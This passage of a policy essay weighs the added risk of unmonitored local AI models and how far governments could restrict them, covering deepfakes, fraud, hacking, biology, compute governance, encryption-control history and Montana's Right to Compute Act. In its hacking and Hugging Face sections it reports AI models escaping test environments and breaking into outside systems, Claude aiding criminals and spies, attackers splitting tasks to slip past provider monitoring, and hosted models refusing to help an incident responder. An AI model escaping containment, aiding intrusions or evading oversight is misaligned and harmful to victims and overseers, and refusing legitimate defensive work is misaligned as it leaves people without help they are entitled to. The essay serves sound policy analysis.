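Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone who plans to attack thousands of businesses may still prefer it because it costs so much less. Comparing only the models' abilities would miss this kind of marginal risk.

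### When frontier ability reaches the home

Most of these models are too big for an ordinary home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. A criminal group can rent such chips from a cloud company, but the company may ask who is paying.

Epoch AI has also measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming chip, one that costs less than $2,500, to match the best models. In data through August 2025, the lag was six to twelve months, depending on the test. Longterm Wiki puts it at seven months on difficult science questions and twelve on a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

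Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The measurement is also more than a year old and covers general knowledge and reasoning rather than long tasks such as breaking into a network. It still suggests that a government could not rely on the size of frontier models to keep their abilities off home computers for long. If the lag is still about a year, a home computer could run a model about as capable as Kimi K3 by the summer of 2027.

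Tests like these measure what a model can do for researchers who are trying to get the most out of it, not how many people will use it to hurt anyone. Sokhansanj's 2025 review of local AI found little direct evidence on that question, because misuse of local models is hard to trace and the review could identify few studies of them.

### Sexual images

The clearest harm from local models has been sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, with several documented cases of harm to the victims.

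People made fake sexualised images long before generative AI, using programs such as Photoshop. By 2020, a bot on Telegram had used older face-swapping methods to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made this easier and more precise. Someone with technical skill can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill. Hosted image services can refuse such requests, but the safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk considerable.

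The same reasoning applies to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which Kapoor and colleagues warned might overwhelm the police. Casper's remark that people who make them favour open models also suggests that local use matters here. How much it contributes is hard to measure, because one can seldom tell from an image which program made it. The fakes have also become more convincing. In December 2026, Epoch AI reported that American adults could identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney.

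This is strong evidence that unmonitored AI can do serious harm, but it does not support restricting all local AI. The harm comes from image generators, many of which already run on a phone or a laptop, so a ban on running language models at home would do little for the victims. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading. They recommended acting against models that people had specially adapted to make abusive images, and against the distribution of those images.

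### Fraud and propaganda

Fraud is common enough that AI could make it much worse without anyone being able to tell how much. In a February 2026 poll, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, few Americans said they had told the authorities (28% local or state authorities, 15% federal law enforcement). The 58% figure covers scams of every kind, with or without AI, so it is a baseline and not a measure of harm from AI.

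Local models probably add little to email fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example suggests that a hosted model can rarely detect a fraudulent message, so fraudsters have little need to avoid hosted models. Local programs may add more to voice-cloning fraud, because a hosted service could require proof that the speaker had consented to the copying of their voice, and someone using a local program could skip that step.

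The evidence about propaganda is similar. Sokhansanj describes a Russian-backed outlet that published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using GPT-3, a hosted model. A report on the 2024 elections found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the countries that voted, but investigators could identify the model only in a few cases, where the creators said they had used ChatGPT. In tests, people failed more than half the time to distinguish election disinformation written by older local models from human writing. Local models can therefore write convincing propaganda, but propagandists could already use hosted models for this.

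### Hacking

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found stronger evidence of real harm from AI in cybersecurity than in any other field. The best-documented cases involve hosted models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that a group of spies had used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the work in a large hacking campaign. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes criminals who used Anthropic's model and OpenAI's programming agent. Claude wrote them a report, titled "Goldmine", that ranked the companies by how much money each might yield.

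In other cases the danger came from AI companies' own tests rather than from private individuals using their own computers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. MacCarthy adds that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems, and that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems.

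One explanation is that hackers prefer hosted models because those models are better. Another is that investigators find out about hosted use more often, because it leaves records with a provider. Suppose investigators identify the model in one in five attacks that use a hosted model, but only one in fifty that use a local one. Twenty known hosted cases and two known local ones would then imply about a hundred of each. The known cases show that monitoring has not kept hackers away from hosted models, but they are weak evidence of how many hackers use local ones.

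An editor's note to the captured logs gives a reason to expect that unmonitored AI use adds little harm in ordinary break-ins. The hackers had used models at least a generation behind the frontier, and the editor, a professional reverse engineer, thought that less restricted models such as Kimi could probably have done the same work. If the editor was right, banning hosted use would have pushed these hackers towards local models. Since they were using hosted models, a ban on local ones would not have stopped them.

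Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so anyone had been able to download it for nearly three months before the second poll. This counts against a sudden wave of attacks on individuals. But three months is a short time, and a poll of the public would miss thefts from companies that had not noticed them or had kept them quiet.

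### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and make the experiments work.

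Models have improved greatly since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that they now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, practical help that a search engine cannot give. It also estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, so some open models have probably reached a similar level.

Monitoring could make more difference in biology than in fraud or hacking, because hosted providers try to block dangerous biology questions and few innocent users need the answers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, with its own safeguards still in place, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. Someone running GLM-5.2 at home could remove those safeguards, as the CivAI demonstrators had done with another Chinese model.

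But CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy, so even a long, confident answer could have been wrong. Nobody tried to make anything with them. At most, the results show that local models remove one barrier for a would-be attacker. Nobody knows how many attackers that barrier was stopping, and it could be none.

### What monitoring has caught and missed

Anthropic's discovery of the spying campaign is the best evidence that monitoring works. If the spies had used a local model, no provider could have noticed them, and other companies might never have learned how they operated. Logs kept by providers have also helped police afterwards, as in the search for the unidentified man who had told an undercover agent about using a chatbot.

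The same case shows that monitoring can detect misuse late. Claude had done most of the work in a large campaign before the public heard of it, partly because the spies split their attack into smaller tasks. Even a single request can be ambiguous. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that using a closed model to look for security flaws is not necessarily misuse. In its test of GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards, CAISI similarly found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated bad purpose.

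Providers also have to decide what to do about the cases they catch. OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account was a failure of judgement, and a law requiring more records would not have corrected it. A lower threshold for reporting might have, but the police would also have received many more reports about people who were only venting anger or writing fiction.

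Most public knowledge of what monitoring catches comes from providers' own threat reports about accounts they have closed for misuse. These reports can show that particular kinds of misuse happen, but not how common misuse is, because providers can't count the cases they miss. If a company reports 30 hacking cases one year and 60 the next, hackers may have become more active, or the company may have become better at finding them. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and a company that sells hosted models benefits from appearing vigilant.

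An outside body could estimate how many criminals a provider misses by posing as criminals itself. Suppose it secretly opened 100 accounts, used each to prepare a simulated crime, and found that the provider caught 30. If real criminals were equally easy to catch, a provider that reported 60 real cases would have missed about 140 others. Skilled criminals would probably be harder to catch, so the true number might be higher. Until somebody publishes the results of such tests, nobody can say how much protection is lost when a user moves from a hosted model to a local one.

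### The defence of Hugging Face

Unmonitored AI can also prevent harm, and any estimate of the harm it adds should account for that benefit. The clearest example is the defence of Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's software to run code on one of its machines. The attacker then used a swarm of AI agents to steal credentials and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend.

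Hugging Face's own AI system detected the intrusion, and the company then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the hosted models Claude Opus and Fable refused to help. The log was full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face said the models' safeguards could not "distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. This also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

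The captured logs and this case both show monitored AI failing. In the logs, Claude helped criminals choose which companies to steal from. In this case, its safeguards stopped a victim from investigating an attack by OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI had every opportunity to monitor.

*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about how much follows from this. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems which stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, called that overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in people accepting Delangue's claim. In its own account, however, the company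 is more cautious and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would help large companies with time to apply, but not a small business that had never expected to need approval. The victim would also still have to send stolen passwords to another company during an attack. A local model avoids both difficulties, although one commenter on Hugging Face's account wondered whether a firm with much less hardware could have done the same.

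Hosted models also help defenders, and they may help more than open models in finding flaws before anyone exploits them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a sharp rise in disclosures of software flaws after the arrival of Claude Mythos, a sign that AI had begun finding them on a large scale. This supports Toner's case for a delay before open models catch up. The defence of Hugging Face is therefore a good argument for letting companies keep a capable open model ready, but it does not show that every new model should be open at release.

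### What would settle the question

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect.

| Evidence | Unmonitored use adds much if | Unmonitored use adds little if |
|---|---|---|
| Computers seized after AI-assisted crimes | Most offenders used local models for work that hosted models had refused | Most used hosted models, or could have done without AI |
| Criminals whose hosted accounts were closed | They carried on successfully with local models | They gave up, or opened another hosted account |
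| Tests with planted attackers | Providers catch most of them | Providers miss most of them |
| Crime figures after a strong open model appears | Attacks rise faster than before, using methods the new model made possible | The earlier trend continues |

The third row follows from the definition of marginal risk, though it may seem backwards. If providers miss nearly every attacker, a criminal gains little by avoiding those providers. Such a high miss rate should worry people who rely on hosted models for safety, but it is not a reason to suppress local models.

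For biology, the most useful evidence would be an experiment comparing three groups of novices on a harmless laboratory task as difficult as the early stages of making a weapon. The first group would have a search engine, the second a hosted model with working safeguards, and the third an open model without safeguards. If 5%, 8% and 20% of the groups succeeded, respectively, the marginal risk of the open model would come from the 12-percentage-point gap between it and the hosted model, not the 15-point gap between it and the search engine. If the two groups with models did equally well, the case for treating local models differently would be weak, even if the models' answers sounded alarming.

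Waiting for real attacks would be a poor substitute for experiments, especially if one successful attack could be as destructive as Bostrom fears. Suppose that open models led to a catastrophic attack once every five years on average. There would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in the first two years. It is reassuring if fraud and ordinary hacking haven't increased, because criminals make thousands of attempts and any large change should soon become visible. Not having seen an epidemic is much less reassuring, so a government worried about epidemics has to rely on experiments, and should be willing to publish enough of the results for outsiders to check its conclusions.

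## Whether suppression can be enforced

Even if experiments showed that unmonitored AI added a great deal of harm, a government would still need a way to make it scarce. A law that nobody can enforce fails the second step of the proportionality test, because it does nothing to achieve its goal. If only honest people obey the law, it may leave them worse defended than before. Governments have far more control over the training of new models than over the use of finished ones, because training takes machines that are hard to hide.

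### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Compute governance means controlling AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that this is feasible because large collections of chips are conspicuous. A data centre of the type that trained GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts and can cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a supply of electricity. According to one estimate the paper cites, only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

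Chips are also easy to withhold and to count. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging it. An inspector can count the chips in a building and use their specifications to work out how much training they could do. Very few companies can make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips for other firms, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on machines that only one company, ASML, builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind most used for AI.

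Sastry and colleagues rate chips against the other things that go into AI, and against the model that comes out.

| | Chips | Data | Training methods | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Ease of withholding | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

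The last column shows why suppression is harder than it looks. Only a few dozen organisations train the best models, and each can keep its weights private. But once one of them publishes its weights, the small number of developers no longer makes that model easier to suppress.

Existing laws make only limited use of the advantages chips offer for enforcement. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent way to check the figures developers reported. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody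 has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide their activity.

Chips that measured their own use would be more reliable, but they do not yet exist in a form that governments could depend on. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. Ansari warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated during those five and a half to eight years.

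### Why control over training does not extend to use

A developer trains a model once, on thousands of chips, but anyone who has the weights can then run a copy on far fewer. Sastry and colleagues say this makes it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a given model. Keeping the weights secret does not fully solve the problem, because criminals or foreign spies might steal them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulating every use of AI is neither feasible nor desirable, and that governments therefore need to regulate development as well. Scher and colleagues follow the same logic in their draft treaty, which puts its limits on training.

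Governments have some control over the use of the largest models because these models need so much hardware. Kimi K3's weights, for example, would fill the memory of about 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. But this control only delays private use of a given ability, by about a year if the lag that Epoch AI measured continues.

A government could try to extend compute governance to gaming cards. But companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people who want to play games, so a register of their owners would mostly list households. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. If governments follow that advice, they can use compute governance to limit which models people will have in future, but not to find out what people do with the models they already have.

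### Training without one large site

Even control over training depends on the assumption that a big training run needs a big building, and that assumption has become less secure. Kryś and colleagues explain that developers usually train several copies of a model at once, give each copy a different part of the data, and regularly combine what the copies have learned. Combining them frequently requires extremely fast connections, so the chips had to sit close together. Newer methods let each copy train alone for longer between exchanges, often cutting communication by a factor of as much as 500, so some training can now run over ordinary internet connections.

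The biggest training runs draw as much electricity as about 80,000 households, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections that they will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, roughly fifty times as much. Few places can supply that, so a large company may prefer to spread one run over several sites, which is called distributed training. This makes it harder to judge a run's size from any single site, but a government can still order the company to stop.

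If a model is trained on a decentralised network, there may be nobody a government can order to stop. In a fully decentralised network, the computers would organise the work among themselves, and new ones could join without anyone's approval. If some failed or were seized by the police, the rest could carry on. Kryś and colleagues call this a "no off-switch" problem, and report that developers of decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution. A fully decentralised network that only ran a finished model would have the same problem.

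No such network has trained a model close to the frontier. The closest attempts by mid-2025, such as INTELLECT-1, produced models with about ten billion weights that did worse on tests than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues caution that the developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked. Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, though training a model is a very different kind of work.

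*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* reports more recent results, from developers with an interest in the method's success. They split a small language model into blocks and trained each block separately. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 3.89, compared with about 3.74 for a model trained in the usual way, but that experiment ran on one chip. A run over the public internet reached only about 6.1, although it is unclear how much of the difference came from the network. In simulations, quality fell sharply when less than about 60% of the computers' work arrived in time. These results are encouraging for small models but are only weak evidence on whether volunteers could train a large one.

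The rules may also lag behind the technology. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that current and proposed thresholds are vulnerable to developers who disperse their hardware, and recommends registering a wider range of equipment.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect large-scale computing to remain important. The new methods change where the chips can be located, but not how many are needed for training. A company with huge data centres can adopt any improvement that volunteers discover, and can better afford the fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore think that export controls on chips will remain useful. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences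 improve.

The problem is therefore more serious for some policies than for others. A government that only wants to know what the leading developers are doing can tolerate volunteer networks that are years behind. But if a treaty forbids everyone to train a model beyond a fixed size, these networks are a problem even if they would take years to reach that size.

### Mueller's argument and the case for partial enforcement

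Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks it is a mistake to try to govern AI as a general capability. His *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) argues that the term "AI" covers many applications of machine learning rather than a single technology. These applications all run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. Mueller examined five proposals for governing AI and found that they would require control over all four parts of that system. A government that restricted chips, for example, would still have to deal with free software and the networks that distribute it worldwide. Governing AI as a general capability would therefore require total control of distributed computing. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead.

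This is a strong argument against any policy meant to ensure that nobody runs a certain kind of model in private. To enforce such a policy, a government would have to control what people download, store and run on their computers. Under Mueller's alternative, a regulator could inspect a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but someone planning an attack would not submit their use of AI for inspection.

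Supporters of controls can also reply that they don't need total control, because incomplete enforcement still slows people down and deters some. The newsletter writer freedomtomato, a critic of American restrictions, concedes in *Fencing the Wrong Animal* that "friction is not futility" and that leaky controls still raise costs.

American controls on chips for China are the best available test. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies lawfully bought large numbers of advanced AI chips, got round the limits by renting chips through the cloud, and kept restricted chipmaking machines in service. Yet the committee also concluded that China's difficulty in obtaining chipmaking equipment had left it with weaker chips, a dependence on foreign cloud companies and less capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports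 that leading Chinese founders put their country about two years behind the United States because of its shortage of computing power. Testers have measured a gap of only a few months between published Chinese models and American ones, so the shortage seems real but the size of its effect is uncertain.

The controls may have become less effective since then. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers have learned to do more with less computing power and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to police it. It predicts that people will get round any single control and recommends several layers instead, including limits on training and on access to running models. A more hostile article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

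Slowing down a rival state is also easier than stopping a lone attacker. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips to compete, so a shortage hurts even if many get through, whereas an attacker needs only one copy of one model. Partial enforcement would still protect people from attackers not determined enough to look for an illegal copy, and would give everyone else time to prepare. It would do little against a group willing to spend months planning an attack. Incomplete suppression can therefore have some value, but its supporters should credit it with delaying some attacks and stopping less determined attackers, not with preventing all the harm they fear.

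### Five places to control open weights

A government could regulate several parties between the developer who trains an open-weight model and the person who runs it at home.

| Point of control | What a government could require | What would escape | Whom officials would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Tests or permission before release | Foreign publishers and stolen models | A few dozen developers |
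| Hosting sites | Removal of listed models | Copies already downloaded, and sites abroad | Websites |
| Cloud companies | Refusal to run listed models, and identity checks | Privately owned computers and foreign clouds | Companies, and in some cases their customers |
| Business users | A ban on unapproved models | Criminals and private individuals | Firms, through audits and contracts |
| Individuals | A ban on possession or use | Anyone the police have no reason to suspect | Potentially everyone with a computer |

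Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models worked because the company still controlled those models. But Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

American export rules have not restricted published model weights. A January 2025 rule brought the weights of certain closed models under export control but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, broadly exempted published ones. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would end open access by making developers check who their users are, and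 would still do little about domestic misuse.

Control is therefore most effective just before publication, when the fewest people are involved and the weights have not yet spread. But a government can test only the developers within its reach, and many of the strongest open models come from China. China may restrict some of these releases itself. Cheung and Wang describe a tiered system taking shape there, in which companies could freely release basic models, the state would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay in the country. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) also reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights. Such rules would serve the state's interests and might not stop a release that was dangerous only to foreigners. Still, they suggest that an agreement between governments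 on testing is more realistic than it sounds.

If a dangerous model is released, the next measure is to have hosting sites remove it. Most people look for models on a handful of websites, so removal would quickly reduce casual use. Existing copies would remain, and determined people would find them. Officials could enforce removal without monitoring anyone's conversations. If they also demanded to know who had already downloaded the model, they would go beyond restricting supply and start investigating everyone who had downloaded it, including people who were only curious.

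### Barring companies from unapproved models

American proposals in 2026 focused on companies. Sharma reports that after the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to trade with. MacCarthy's proposal would apply to any open model that failed a safety assessment, whatever its country of origin. But Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence budget law of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

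Companies are much easier to deter than criminals. Suppose a firm would save $200,000 a year by using a banned model, but has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined $5 million. The expected fine is $500,000, which exceeds the savings, so the firm has good reason to stop. A ransomware gang already risks long prison sentences, so a fine for using a banned model would hardly affect its plans. This is why Amodei thought that barring American businesses from Chinese models would do nothing to prevent attacks.

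A ban on business use could still make open models scarcer in the long run, because their developers would lose customers. Sharma says that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that the company's income from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since the release. If companies everywhere stopped paying, Moonshot would have less reason to publish its next model. But a ban in one country would not stop companies elsewhere from paying, and other countries are adopting Chinese models partly to avoid depending on the United States. A business ban would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems.

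Officials would also have to decide what counted as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running one on local servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. A rule based on nationality doesn't settle these cases well, because a few hours of retraining can change a model's politics without changing its origin, and a thorough rebuild may leave little of the original. A rule based on dangerous abilities is easier to apply, since officials can test each version.

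The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises a broader doubt about whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. Limiting easy access is still valuable against some dangers, because an amateur who can't find a model on an ordinary website may give up. But it also affects small businesses that lack the time or expertise to find a lawful alternative. Truth on the Market would abandon export controls and rely instead on the firms that give people access to models, which can respond to misuse by particular customers.

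### When enforcement reaches private people

Controls on publishers and websites need no information about what any private person does with AI. Controls on cloud companies are different because some of their customers are individuals. An identity check, like Mill's register of poison buyers, records who the customer is but not which model they run. To enforce a ban on particular models, the company would have to examine what its customers were doing, which sealed enclaves are designed to prevent. The government would then have to let the company certify which software each enclave ran, or forbid private inference for everyone. Certification is less intrusive because it could identify the model without revealing the conversation.

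No company is there to check what people run at home. If the police enforced a ban on possession only by investigating suspects, other people would keep their privacy, but some would still have the banned model. A government unwilling to accept this would have to search for copies without suspecting anyone in particular, perhaps by scanning people's files or requiring the hidden software that Doctorow warned about. Officials would also have to monitor internet traffic to find volunteers taking part in shared networks.

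Enforcement begins to require general surveillance when a government tries to find the last copies of a model, rather than just stop companies from supplying it. A policy meant only to make the model scarce can stop before that point, but one meant to eliminate it cannot. The logging rule would also require general surveillance, because enforcing it would mean detecting every unrecorded conversation.

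### The American controls on encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to limit strong encryption, which, like private AI, is software that people can run at home without anyone's permission. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the FBI wanted its wiretaps to keep working, so the government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Americans could still use any encryption they liked within the country. Sastry and colleagues mention an earlier failed attempt, in the 1970s, to restrict RSA, an encryption method still in use.

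The controls mainly limited the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. From 1992, companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and offered foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

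In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while officials kept copies of the keys for wiretaps. It is the nearest precedent for the logging rule, although it was voluntary and officials would have needed legal authority to listen. Hardly anyone outside the government bought it, and in 1994 a researcher found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking official access.

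US export controls did not keep strong encryption from people determined to get it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

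But the controls did delay strong encryption in the software that most people used. For much of the decade, a foreigner who bought an American browser got protection that an intelligence agency could break. Many Americans got the same weak protection because companies did not want to maintain two versions. If the aim was to go on reading the messages of people who took no special precautions, the policy had some success, but it probably did very little to stop terrorists from hiding their plans.

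The government gave way partly because computers became fast enough to break the permitted keys. In 1997 a graduate student using about 250 university computers found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost under $250,000 to find a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values, in less than three days. Online shops and banks needed stronger encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. Court rulings on whether code is speech added to the pressure. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

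Before that, in 1997, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a measure that would have banned the sale, even within the United States, of encryption that did not give the authorities immediate access. It never became law, but it supports Doctorow's warning that a failed control on supply can lead to calls for a control on everyone. The export rules also caused harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the weak 1990s encryption, which programmers had never removed.

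Frontier AI still depends on chip factories and large data centres, which a government could control. Encryption had no equivalent, because one skilled programmer could write PGP and it ran on any home computer. Encryption is also mainly a defence, and its spread made most people safer. A model that could teach a novice to make a virus would threaten people who had never used it, so a government would have a much better reason to restrict it than it had to weaken the encryption in web browsers.

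Delay also affects AI differently from encryption. A sound 128-bit cipher from the early 1990s still can't be broken by trying every key, so people who had one didn't need to wait for a better one, but a local model soon falls behind newer ones. A government that can't recall old models can therefore still affect private AI by controlling the next generation. However, it has to repeat the effort with every generation, and the people it holds back lose more each time. The effort and the losses may be justified for a model that helps novices make viruses. For a model that writes better letters or explains a diagnosis more clearly, the encryption controls are a discouraging precedent, because those controls left millions of ordinary users less safe while the people the government most feared could get PGP for free.

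## What the law allows

Even if a government could enforce a ban on private AI, the ban might be illegal. Some American legislators want laws that rule out such bans in advance, and Montana's were the first to succeed, in April 2025.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how the state and its local governments may restrict people who own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. It is harder to pass than the proportionality test because the government's interest must be of the highest order, not merely legitimate. The Act covers hardware, software, cryptography, machine learning and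 analogue tools, so it seems to protect a laptop running a language model.

The phrase "for lawful purposes" prevents a fraudster from using the Act as a defence, but its scope is unclear. If Montana adopted the logging rule, the state could argue that unrecorded use was no longer lawful, so the Act did not protect it. On that reading, the Act would protect only what nobody had yet banned, which would make it nearly useless. A court would more sensibly ask what the person was using the model for, and would treat writing a letter as a lawful purpose whether or not the use was logged.

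The wording also leaves unclear which restrictions the test covers. It applies to those that infringe the rights to property and free expression. A court could decide that every restriction on using a computer does so, or it could make the owner prove the infringement first.

The Act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal or override it. It therefore restrains county councils and state agencies more than it restrains the legislature. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*, which welcomes the law, presents it mainly as a protection against excessive local ordinances.

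The Montana Act offers no protection against federal restrictions. The Montana Code Annotated's *Preemption by federal law* (2025) provides that nothing in the Act pre-empts, or displaces, federal law. This provision only makes explicit what the US Constitution already requires, since valid federal laws are supreme over state laws.

| Measure | Would the Act block it? |
|---|---|
| A county forbids residents to run language models at home | Almost certainly |
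| Montana adopts the logging rule by regulation | Very probably, because the rule covers harmless models |
| Montana forbids people to possess a model that helps novices make viruses | Probably not, if the evidence is good |
| Montana punishes people who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes | No |
| Congress restricts open-weight models | No |
| A company closes a customer's account | No |

The deepfake row follows from the Act's examples of compelling interests, which also include preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature would have accepted only interests in public health or safety. The final list does not mention biological attacks, but it is not exhaustive, and judges would be unlikely to regard preventing an epidemic as a minor interest. They would instead have to decide whether a measure short of a ban would have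 worked.

### Other states and the charge of protecting industry

New Hampshire considered a stronger measure, an amendment to the state constitution under which the right of individuals to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". The legislature could not have repealed it with an ordinary law. LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025) records that the amendment had three Republican sponsors and that the state House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

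A separate New Hampshire bill, HB 1124, would create the right by ordinary statute. Chinault presented *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* to the House committee on commerce and consumer affairs on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. According to the testimony, the bill would stop the state from banning lawful computing solely because of its scale, energy use or intensity, and the state would have to justify restrictions by "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk". Ohio's HB 392, introduced in the summer of 2025, follows Montana's law more closely. It had received several hearings by the time Chinault testified, but neither bill had become law.

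The requirement of demonstrable harm would make HB 1124 restrict the state much more than Montana's Act does in the cases that worry safety campaigners most. Nobody has yet started an epidemic with a local model, so New Hampshire might be unable to act against a model until an epidemic occurred, even if the model had failed every biological test. The rule about scale would also prevent a ban based only on training FLOP. A sensible court might accept a well-designed experiment as a demonstration of harm, but supporters present the bill as a barrier to precaution, and a judge could reasonably read it that way.

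One criticism of right-to-compute laws is that they mainly protect industry. Montana's Act does not distinguish between someone with a laptop and a company with a data centre, and the company has far more to gain from a right to challenge regulations. The Act's one safety requirement is also light. The bill's original title called for shutdown capabilities in AI-controlled critical infrastructure, but the enacted version requires only that the operator write a risk management policy once the system is running.

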